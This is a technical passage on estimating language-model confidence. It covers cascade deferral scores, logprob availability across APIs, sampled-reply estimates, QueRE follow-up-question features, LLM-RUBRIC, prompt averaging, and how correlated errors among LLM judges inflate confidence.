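*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) uses such statistics to decide when a question should go to a larger model. In a cascade, a small model answers each question first, and the question is deferred to a large model if its score falls below a threshold. The experiments use FLAN-T5, a family of models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and mainly defer questions from the Base model to the Large model. Raising the threshold increases the share of deferred questions from 0 to 1, and the paper measures success by the cascade's average quality over that range. An uninformative score does no better than deferring questions at random.

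With the sum of logprobs as the score, the cascade deferred mostly long outputs, because every extra token lowers the sum regardless of the text's quality. This effect is called length bias. In French-to-English translation, however, longer outputs from the Base model were in fact somewhat worse (length had a correlation of −0.20 with an automatic quality score), and the longest ones often repeated a phrase over and over. A perfect rule, which defers according to the true difference in quality between the two models, also deferred long outputs more often, but this tendency was weaker than with the sum.

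Dividing the sum by the number of tokens over-corrected, and the cascade then deferred too many short outputs, probably because token probabilities tended to rise during a translation. Uncertain early tokens therefore make up a larger share of a short output than of a long one, where predictable later tokens can dilute them, as in the 25-token answer above.

The minimum token probability was low for translations with repetitions or unknown characters, and the 0.8-quantile was low for short, uncertain translations. The table shows the cascade's average quality on six of the 17 datasets, measured by the automatic score for translation and by accuracy for the other tasks. The values for random deferral are calculated from the percentage changes that Gupta and colleagues report.

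| Dataset | Random | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.4-quantile | 0.8-quantile | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.644 | 0.627 | 0.642 | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.711 |
| TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.408 | 0.410 | 0.399 | 0.398 | 0.409 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili questions | 0.155 | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.166 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.163 |
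| German to French | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.392 | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.404 |
| French to English | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.614 | 0.619 |

No single quantile works well on every dataset. The 0.8-quantile is the best of the three on MNLI and the worst on the Swahili questions, where it does about 10% worse than random deferral. The minimum has the opposite pattern. All five scores tie on BoolQ and IMDb because the expected answers are one token long, which makes the sum, the average and every quantile the same number.

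### A network trained on quantiles

Gupta and colleagues therefore used a neural network to combine the statistics. Its 22 inputs are the sum, the average and 20 quantiles. Eleven of the quantiles lie between 0 and 0.1, which gives the network the most detail about the least likely tokens. The network has five layers of 32 units. They trained a separate network for each dataset, using up to 10,000 examples and holding back a fifth of them to decide when to stop.

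Simpler vectors worked less well. One such vector lists the probabilities in token order and pads the end with zeros, so its seventh input might be the probability of a name in one answer and of a comma in the next. Sorting the probabilities before padding did not fix the problem, because the seventh-lowest value means something different in a list of ten than in a list of 100, whereas the 0.1-quantile means the same thing in both.

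Separate features for each position are more practical when the task fixes the format of the answer. Bono, Belotti and Palmonari (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, had language models match table cells to entries in the Wikidata knowledge base. They kept the highest probability and the entropy at each of the first ten generated tokens as separate features. They also tried the same measurements on the closing lines of the prompt, which are identical every time. A random forest learned to predict how much ten sampled answers would vary, so training needed no correctness labels. However, variation does not reveal a repeated mistake, and Gemma-2-9B gave the same wrong answer all ten times for 10% of the cells.

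For tasks with right and wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues trained their network on labels that were 1 if the large model was right and the small model was wrong, and 0 otherwise. A low output can therefore mean that the small model is right or that both models are wrong. Using the same 22 features in a confidence estimator would require retraining the network on whether the small model's answer is correct.

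The network beat all five simple scores on seven of the 17 datasets, tied with the best of them on three and did worse than the best on seven. Most of the shortfalls were tiny, and the largest were on the Indonesian and Swahili parts of TyDiQA, where the plain sum did best. These two parts have fewer than 3,700 training examples each, compared with about 10,000 for most of the other datasets, which may explain the network's weaker results there.

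Gupta and colleagues also measured how well each score predicted the label itself, which for translation is whether the large model's output was better. The table gives the AUROC.

| Dataset | Sum | Average | Best quantile | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| German to French | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On TriviaQA, the sum is much worse than guessing. Questions with a very low sum are probably too hard for the large model as well, so deferring them gains nothing. Reversing the order of the sum would raise its AUROC to 0.69, against the network's 0.68, and would give an average cascade accuracy of about 0.095, against the network's 0.097. So on this dataset the network may have learned little more than to reverse the order. On MNLI, the best quantile reached 0.73 and the network 0.86, so the combination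 clearly added information.

### Five scores in a logistic regression

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, repeated the comparison with newer models. The study used eight of them, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and chose the best cascade for each of 500 budgets. Five deferral scores came straight from the token probabilities:

- the geometric mean of the token probabilities
- the lowest token probability
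- the gap between the top two tokens, averaged over positions
- the negentropy (one minus the entropy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), averaged over positions
- the lowest negentropy at any position

A logistic regression combined the five scores to predict whether the current model's answer was right. Bouchard fitted one regression per model on half of each benchmark's questions, about 1,000 in most cases, and tested the cascades on the other half. A ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large weights) used the same five scores to predict the gain from moving to the next model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two-model cascades added over the best single model within budget, averaged over budgets and 50 random splits.

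| Benchmark | Worst single score | Best single score | Logistic regression | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.50 | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| TriviaQA | 5.27 | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6.62 |
| MATH | 2.33 | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.02 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.97 | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.79 | 7.09 | 5.98 | 6.48 |

The logistic regression beat all five single scores only on TriviaQA, by 0.11 points. On LiveCodeBench it was 1.11 points behind the best single score. The ridge regression, whose target is closer to the one Gupta and colleagues used, beat the single scores on TriviaQA and MATH.

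The logistic regression predicted correctness better than these gains suggest. In the selected two-model cascades, it had a higher AUROC for the first model's correctness than any single score on four of the five benchmarks. It beat the best single score by 0.022 on SimpleQA (0.748 against 0.726) and by less than 0.01 on the other three. On MATH, its AUROC was 0.678, below the lowest negentropy's 0.692. The comparison is approximate because the first model in the cascade could differ from score to score. Small gains are unsurprising because all five features summarise the same list of probabilities. But the best single score varied between benchmarks, and with the regression a developer doesn't have to guess which one to use.

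Bouchard proves a formula that explains how better discrimination can produce a worse cascade. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the base rates of the two models, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the AUROC of the first model's score for predicting whether the first and the second model are right. Averaged over all deferral rates, the accuracy gained over random deferral is

$$b_1(1-b_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - b_2(1-b_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right)$$

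A score that partly measures question difficulty raises both $A_1$ and $A_2$. On SimpleQA, replacing the average negentropy with the logistic regression raised $A_1$ from 0.696 to 0.748 and $A_2$ from 0.573 to 0.624, while the gain over random deferral fell from 1.18 to 0.56 points. The higher $A_1$ is still an improvement for a confidence estimator, which only has to predict whether the answer it receives is right.

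The gap and the two negentropy scores also depend on how many alternatives the software can see. Bouchard requested the 15 likeliest tokens at each position, but the service that ran the Llama models, Together AI, returned only five. The calculation rescales the visible probabilities to sum to one, and this can change the scores a great deal. Take the earlier position with one token at 0.30 and 70 at 0.01:

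| Visible tokens | Gap after rescaling | Negentropy |
|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Top 15 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Top 5 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Truncating the list of alternative tokens makes an uncertain position look fairly safe. A separate regression for each model can adapt to this, but an estimator trained on 15 alternatives will receive inflated scores if a new service returns only five.

### Which services return the probabilities

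Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the full probability distribution over tokens at every position. With a commercial model, the provider decides how much of this distribution to return. According to OpenAI's chat interface reference page, *Create chat completion*, the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

OpenAI's older models that answer without reasoning can return logprobs. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* states that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered logprobs since the first, o1-preview. The error message for the GPT-5 series, quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, is "logprobs are not supported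 with reasoning models".

In one partial exception, the user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got logprobs from both models by turning reasoning off. The user wanted them as a confidence signal for classification labels, but the list of logprobs came back empty whenever the request also required the reply to follow a fixed data format, as classification software often does.

OpenAI's newest models no longer provide token probabilities. The documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for connecting programs to language models, lists logprobs among the settings that GPT-6 and later models do not support, and the toolkit removes these settings from any request to them. These models include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI now recommends for demanding work, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it recommends for everyday work.

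Whether logprobs are available can depend on the interface as well as the model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an OpenAI-compatible interface. Someone replied that this interface did not yet support logprobs for Gemini.

### Counting sampled replies

When a service doesn't return token probabilities, a developer can estimate them by asking the same question several times and counting the replies. If 17 of 20 replies to a follow-up question are "yes", the estimated probability of "yes" is 0.85. With a reasoning model, the count also reflects variation between chains of reasoning, which a single logprob doesn't capture.

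Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, analyse how the counting error affects a logistic regression trained on yes-probabilities. Suppose there are $n$ labelled answers and $k$ sampled replies for each feature. Sam and colleagues prove that the fitted weights approach the best possible weights at the rate

$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}\right)$$

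The first term is the usual error from a limited number of labelled answers. The second comes from the counting and disappears only if $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$. To keep the second term as small as the first, $k$ has to grow in proportion to $n$. With $k$ fixed at 20, collecting more labelled answers does not remove the error. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it does not give the size of the error for a particular $n$ and $k$.

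In practice the loss can be small. Sam and colleagues tested sampled estimates on GPT-3.5's answers to HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up content, and AUROC fell by less than 0.02. They drew the samples from top-token probabilities they already had, so the test measures only the counting error, not other differences that might arise with a service that returns only text. The number of replies required is another obstacle. Sam and colleagues use about 50 follow-up questions, so taking 20 samples of each would require 1,000 short replies for every answer.

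Counting samples works worst for probabilities near 1. If the true yes-probability is 0.99, the chance that 20 samples are all "yes" is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. If it is 0.999, the chance is 98%. Both features will therefore usually equal exactly 1, although the odds of "yes" are about 100 to 1 in the first case and 1,000 to 1 in the second. A 95% chance of seeing at least one "no" requires about 300 samples at 0.99 and about 3,000 at 0.999. Counting only 20 samples discards most of the information in probabilities this close to 1.

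A count of 20 out of 20 also has infinite log-odds. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both counts, so 20 to 0 becomes 20.5 to 0.5, which has log-odds of 3.7. With the same correction, 19 to 1 has log-odds of 2.6. A single "no" that occurs by chance therefore lowers the feature by more than one unit, even if the underlying probability is the same.

The service's sampling settings can also prevent unlikely answers from appearing in the samples. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability of $p$. One post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that OpenAI's interface previously rejected any top-p value other than 0.98 for some models. At that setting, a "yes" with probability 0.99 reaches the required total by itself, so no number of samples would produce a "no".

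## Pooling probabilities from several prompts into one vector

Bouchard's five deferral scores all summarise the same list of token probabilities, so combining them added little. A follow-up question produces a new probability, which may carry information that the answer's own tokens lack. A developer can ask many such questions, join the yes-probabilities end to end in one vector (concatenation), and train a small model to weight them. Averaging would instead reduce the replies to a single number before training.

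### Fifty yes-probabilities in a logistic regression

Sam and colleagues call their version of this method QueRE. The target model first answers a question $x$ with its likeliest text, $a$. The software then appends a follow-up question $q_j$ to the question and answer and records the rescaled yes-probability as a feature:

$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

It does the same for every other follow-up question, starting each time from the original question and answer, so no reply can influence another and all the questions can run in parallel.

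Sam and colleagues wrote nine of the questions themselves, including "Are you sure?" and "Would you change your answer?". They asked GPT-4 for another 40 short yes/no questions that would get a language model to explain its behaviour. Many of these are unrelated to the answer, such as "Can you create images?" and "Do you require an internet connection to function?". The vector also includes the yes-probability for "Will you answer this question correctly?", asked before the model sees its answer, and for "Do you think your answer is correct?", asked afterwards. The second of these is also one of the nine, so it appears in the vector twice. For tasks with fixed answer options, the vector also includes the probability of each option.

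A logistic regression turns the vector into a confidence:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j)}}$$

Here is the calculation for "Canberra" with only four features and invented weights.

| Follow-up question | Yes-probability | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you think your answer is correct? | 0.91 | 2.0 | 1.82 |
| Would you change your answer? | 0.20 | −1.5 | −0.30 |
| Are you able to explain your answer? | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
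| Can you create images? | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The products sum to 1.80. Adding the constant $w_0$ of 0.20 gives log-odds of 2.0, which correspond to a confidence of 0.88. The regression learns the sign of each weight from labelled answers, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a "yes" should raise or lower the confidence.

QueRE uses the raw probabilities instead of converting them to log-odds, so saturation is a problem. If one answer has a yes-probability of 0.999 and another has 0.9999, a weight of 2.0 on that feature makes the log-odds of their confidences differ by only 0.0018.

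Sam and colleagues trained a separate regression, with a penalty on large weights, for each dataset and target model. They trained on up to 5,000 labelled answers for the smaller Llama models and 1,000 for LLaMA3-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and tested on up to 1,000 more.

### Uneven results on familiar tasks

Semantic entropy, one of the methods compared with QueRE, measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. The software samples ten answers, uses a small language model to group those that imply each other, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. The result is 0.80 if seven answers mean "Canberra", two mean "Sydney" and one means "Melbourne", and 0 if all ten mean "Canberra", however they are worded. The table compares the AUROC of semantic entropy, self-consistency, the probability of "yes" in response to "Do you think your answer is correct?" and the full QueRE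 vector on two sets of questions with free-form answers.

| Questions | Target model | One yes-probability | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | LLaMA3-3B | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| | LLaMA3-8B | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| | LLaMA3-70B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
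| SQuAD | LLaMA3-3B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| | LLaMA3-8B | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| | LLaMA3-70B | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

QueRE ranked the Llama models' answers very well, but on Natural Questions it did worse than semantic entropy for both GPT models. For GPT-4o-mini, adding about 50 features to the single yes-probability raised AUROC by only 0.0002. The amount of training data cannot explain the gap between the Llama and GPT models, because LLaMA3-70B also had only 1,000 training answers.

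The very high Llama scores on SQuAD may be partly due to the labels. Sam and colleagues assigned them by exact matching, which may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording. Semantic entropy, which ignores wording, scored close to chance on SQuAD. The follow-up questions may have detected the format of an answer as well as its truth, and an estimator that detects badly formatted answers would be much less useful for finding false ones.

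QueRE's AUROC varied across tasks with fixed options. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 for the Llama models and was about 0.8 for the GPT models. On WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, it was between 0.53 and 0.55 for four of the five target models and 0.62 for GPT-4o-mini. Linear models trained on the Llama models' internal activations did no better than 0.59 on WinoGrande, so the difficulty was not specific to follow-up questions. QueRE did better than it had on WinoGrande on tasks that require working out an answer. Its AUROC on grade-school mathematics was 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, and on programming problems it was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini.

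Activations contain far more numbers than QueRE's vector, but they did not always work better. For LLaMA3-70B on Natural Questions, a linear model on the activations had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.95 for QueRE. The linear model had thousands of inputs and 1,000 training answers, so it could easily have fitted accidental patterns. On DHate, however, a test of recognising hate speech, the activations separated LLaMA3-70B's right and wrong answers perfectly, while QueRE had an AUROC of 0.79.

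Sam and colleagues also compared calibration on Natural Questions, WinoGrande, DHate and BoolQ. Estimators that used the QueRE vector generally had much lower ECE than those that used answer probabilities, although on WinoGrande QueRE could barely rank answers. The training method limits calibration because Sam and colleagues balanced the regression, which gives right and wrong answers the same total influence, however many there are of each. If 80% of a target model's answers are right, an answer with no distinguishing features should get a confidence of 0.8, but a balanced regression gives it about 0.5. Balancing has little effect on the ranking, so this error barely affects AUROC.

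### More questions, unrelated text and a deeper network

Adding follow-up questions improved AUROC, with diminishing returns. For LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD, five to ten questions gave an AUROC of about 0.9 in 0.17 seconds per answer. The full set gave 0.949 in 0.89 seconds. Semantic entropy reached only 0.521 and took 2.44 seconds because it has to generate ten complete answers.

Sam and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 40 diverse questions and, separately, for 40 similar ones that included rephrasings of the same question. The diverse set did not reliably work better than the similar set on BoolQ or Natural Questions. Questions that look the same to a person can evidently produce different features, which fits the large changes in "yes" replies that Hasan and colleagues found after small changes in wording. Questions on different topics can also produce nearly the same feature, for example if a model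 says "yes" to almost everything.

Sentences unrelated to the question also produced useful features. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences of about 20 words each, with openings such as "Rain pattered gently on the window". Each one took the place of a follow-up question after the question and answer, and the probability of "yes" was recorded as before. On SQuAD, Natural Questions and HaluEval, follow-up questions generally worked better for LLaMA3-8B, but the unrelated sentences still helped predict whether its answers were right.

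The probability of "yes" after a sentence about rain still depends on the question and answer that precede it, so it is an arbitrary measurement of the model's state. A regression can use it if it tends to be slightly higher after right answers than after wrong ones. The same may be true of "Can you create images?", so a large weight on a follow-up question does not mean that the target model was assessing its own answer. The feature might instead vary with the subject of the original question. If a model is bad at dates, any measurement that changes when the original question is about a date will help predict its errors on a dataset that includes such questions.

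A linear model can only add up the evidence from each feature, but a neural network can also learn that one reply matters only in combination with another. Sam and colleagues replaced the regression with a five-layer network that had eight units in each hidden layer, and tested it on seven datasets with two Llama models.

| Dataset | LLaMA3-8B, linear | LLaMA3-8B, network | LLaMA3-70B, linear | LLaMA3-70B, network |
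|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| SQuAD | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.894 | 0.908 |
| BoolQ | 0.840 | 0.869 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.833 | 0.839 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| WinoGrande | 0.533 | 0.515 | 0.545 | 0.518 |
| HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.600 | 0.613 |
| DHate | 0.858 | 0.871 | 0.790 | 0.781 |

The network had the higher AUROC in 9 of the 14 comparisons, but its average gain was only 0.003. A weighted sum of these features captures most of their information about correctness.

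### Nine rubric questions and a judge's rating

When a follow-up question has more than two possible replies, the feature vector can include the probability of each. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to predict how people would rate conversations with an assistant that answers questions about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. For each conversation, GPT-3.5 answered nine questions in separate prompts. Eight were about particular qualities, such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and one was about overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4.

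Eight of the nine questions have four possible replies and one has three, which makes 35 probabilities in all. Unlike QueRE, the method does not rescale the probabilities for each question to sum to one. If the model gives the replies 1 to 4 a total probability of only 0.7, with the rest on other outputs, rescaling would hide this. With the raw probabilities, the network can learn to give that reply less weight. In practice, the totals were very close to 1, so the choice not to rescale cannot have made much difference.

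People also use rating scales differently, and some judges rarely give a 4. Hashemi and colleagues therefore gave their network shared weights for all judges and additional weights for each judge $a$. If $x$ is the vector of probabilities, the two hidden layers are

$$h_1 = \sigma\bigl((W_1 + W_1^a)[1; x]\bigr), \qquad h_2 = \sigma\bigl((W_2 + W_2^a)[1; h_1]\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit and the 1 allows for a constant term. A softmax with its own shared and personal weights then turns $h_2$ into a probability for each rating that the judge might give. The predicted score is the average rating under this distribution. If the network gives the ratings 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, it predicts 2.8.

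The training data consisted of 741 ratings by 24 professional annotators, who judged 250 synthetic conversations in which a language model also played the user. The network first learned to predict the annotators' answers to all nine questions, then continued training on overall satisfaction alone. For the final test, 13 of the annotators held and rated 223 real conversations with the assistants. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in points on the four-point scale, and the correlation with the human ratings.

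| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's likeliest rating | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| GPT-3.5's expected rating | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Constant guess | 0.82 | none |
| Network, satisfaction question only | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Network, all nine questions | 0.422 | 0.350 |

GPT-3.5's own rating was worse than always guessing the average from the training data. A network trained on GPT-3.5's reply to the satisfaction question was barely better than that guess. Error fell by a large amount only when the other eight questions were added.

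The final error and correlation are hard to reconcile. If ratings have standard deviation $s$, predictions that have correlation $r$ with them must have an error of at least $s\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The real ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a correlation of 0.35 should mean an error of at least 0.75. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the correlation separately for each judge. In that case, some of the reduction in error would come from learning how generous each judge is, which does not help distinguish a judge's good conversations from the bad ones. Without the personal weights, the error was 0.601.

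A question can be useful even if the language model answers it badly. GPT-3.5's expected rating for conciseness correlated at only 0.057 with the human ratings, but leaving that question out raised the error in predicting overall satisfaction from 0.422 to 0.532. Leaving out the question about redundant content made almost no difference (0.424). As with QueRE's unrelated sentences, a feature's value depends on what it adds to the other features.

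The network's probabilities were also well calibrated on synthetic conversations held out from training. The smoothed calibration error was below 0.05 for each of the four ratings. This metric is a version of ECE that weights nearby confidences gradually instead of sorting them into fixed groups.

These probabilities predict how a particular judge will respond, and a user can be satisfied with a false answer. Hashemi and colleagues also tested FActScore, which estimates the share of factually correct sentences in a text, and found that its correlation with satisfaction on the real conversations was only 0.216.

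### Averaging over reworded prompts

Averaging is an older and simpler way to combine prompts. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, gives the basic formula for an answer $y$ and $K$ versions $f_1, \dots, f_K$ of the prompt:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(y \mid f_i(x))$$

If three versions of a prompt give "Canberra" probabilities of 0.91, 0.78 and 0.86, the average is 0.85. Averaging requires no labelled answers, but it makes sense only if a high probability means the same thing in every prompt. In the earlier example, "Do you think your answer is correct?" had a yes-probability of 0.91 and "Would you change your answer?" had one of 0.20. Their average of 0.555 is meaningless because "yes" expresses confidence in response to the first question and doubt in response to the second. A trained regression gives the two probabilities coefficients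 with opposite signs, but anyone who averages them has to subtract the second from 1 first.

Developers can also count how often different prompts produce the same answer. In *Strength in Numbers*, Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) gave T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3 multiple-choice questions using varied prompts, some written by people and some by a language model. Across ten datasets, confidence based on agreement across prompts was better calibrated than the log-probability of the answer to a single prompt. More prompts also allowed finer distinctions, since five prompts can only give agreement in steps of 0.2.

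*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* points out that agreement is limited because it does not reflect how the remaining answers are distributed. Suppose five of ten prompts lead to "Canberra". The other five might all lead to "Sydney", or each might lead to a different city. Agreement is 0.5 in both cases, although "Canberra" is tied with another answer only in the first. A vector that includes the share of every answer, or the entropy of those shares (0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second), distinguishes the two cases.

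Using several prompts also helped in later work. In *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)* (2024), combining as few as three prompts detected factual errors better than the best single prompt on every dataset tested. The combined scores still needed correction, and Platt scaling brought their ECE below 0.07. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which covers models that control robots, averaging over reworded instructions reduced calibration error on all three groups of tasks, and more rewordings generally reduced it further.

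A good calibration score for one prompt does not make the other versions unnecessary. As *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, a well-calibrated method can still give an answer quite different confidences after minor changes to the prompt. Averaging reduces this variation, but only up to a point. If the probability from each prompt varies with standard deviation $s$, and any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

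$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With $s = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, averaging over ten prompts reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.074, and no number of prompts can bring it below about 0.071. Averaging does not reduce a bias that affects every wording equally.

### Why redundant prompts mislead

An average can never exceed its highest input, so it is too cautious when different prompts supply different evidence. Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common and that each of three replies alone implies a 0.8 chance that the answer is right. Each reply is then four times as likely after a right answer as after a wrong one. If the replies are independent for right answers and also for wrong ones, their likelihood ratios multiply:

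$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = 1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

Odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.985. But if the three questions are rewordings that always get the same reply, the second and third add no evidence, so the odds remain 4 to 1 and the probability is 0.8. The three questions give the same numbers in both cases, so telling which result is correct requires data on how the replies vary together over many answers.

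Most real prompts overlap only partly. One can estimate how many independent replies $K$ equally informative replies are worth from their average correlation $\rho$:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

Let $s_j$ be the log-odds implied by reply $j$ alone, which is $\ln 4 = 1.386$ in the example. If these log-odds are normally distributed, with equal variances and the same correlation $\rho$ among right answers and among wrong ones, the correct way to combine them is

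$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\rho}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j$$

For three replies that each imply 0.8, this gives the following results.

| Correlation between replies | Effective number of replies | Weight on each reply | Combined odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.67 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |
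| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |

A logistic regression can learn these weights without anyone calculating the correlation. If it gave each of three identical replies a weight of 1, it would assign a confidence of 0.985 to training answers that were right only 80% of the time. Log loss penalizes this overconfidence, so training reduces the weights until the confidence matches the observed accuracy. The learned weights therefore reflect both how informative the replies are and how much they overlap. Multiplying the odds assumes no overlap, while averaging the log-odds assumes complete overlap.

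Measurements on language models used as judges show that the overlap can be large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

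A trained estimator could learn how much the judges overlap and report 0.91 for a unanimous panel instead of 0.9999. This would correct the confidence without adding the missing evidence, so the panel would still be wrong just as often. Kohli tried established ways of weighting the votes, including some that used the correct labels, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

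Kohli's judges were different models, whereas QueRE puts all its questions to one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, varied both the model and the prompt by giving each of five models two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. Each judge picked the better of two responses. On the RewardBench dataset, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Judges with different prompt styles shared their errors just as much as judges with the same style.

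How much the errors overlapped also depended on the dataset. The correlation between one model's errors under two prompts was 0.078 lower than the correlation between different models' errors on RewardBench, but 0.19 higher on UltraFeedback. The same ten judges were equivalent to 3.4 independent ones on UltraFeedback and 2.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety. Stronger models' errors don't necessarily overlap less. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on a RewardBench sample, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

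Learned weights are correct only if the replies overlap as much as they did in training. If a regression is trained on data in which three replies are independent, it gives each a weight of 1. On a task where the replies always agree, it is then overconfident: when each reply implies 0.8, it outputs 0.985, but only 80% of those answers are right. A regression trained on replies that always agree, with weights of one third, is underconfident when the replies are independent, because it outputs 0.8 when the correct figure is 0.985. In both cases the weights are all wrong by the same factor, so the ranking of the answers stays the same and the error does not affect AUROC.

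The order can also change if only some of the replies stop agreeing. When three features are identical throughout the training data, only the sum of their weights matters, so weights of ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ give the same confidences there as 3, −2 and 0. Suppose that on a new task the second reply becomes uninformative, with log-odds of 0, while the other two still have log-odds of 1.386. The equal weights then give a confidence of 0.72 and the uneven ones 0.985. Both sets fit the training data equally well, but a penalty on large squared weights favours the equal weights, whose squares sum to 0.33 rather than 13. QueRE's regression includes such a penalty, which is a useful safeguard in a vector that contains "Are you sure?", "Are you certain?" and "Are you sure about that?".

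## Training the small network and calibrating it on familiar data

Training mainly minimises the distance between the estimator's confidences and the correctness labels, but it also penalises large weights. Let $x$ be the $d$-dimensional feature vector of one answer. As in QueRE, logistic regression computes the confidence as $c = \sigma(w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

A network with one hidden layer first computes $m$ intermediate values and then applies a logistic regression to them:

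$$h_k = \max\Bigl(0,\; v_{k0} + \sum_{j=1}^{d} v_{kj} x_j\Bigr), \qquad c = \sigma\Bigl(u_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k h_k\Bigr)$$

Each hidden unit outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive, which lets the network respond to combinations of replies. With 50 features, logistic regression has 51 weights, while a network with 32 hidden units, the size tested in *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has 1,665.

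### The training objective

Over $N$ labelled answers, training minimises the log loss LL, as defined in the first section, plus the penalty:

$$\text{LL} + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

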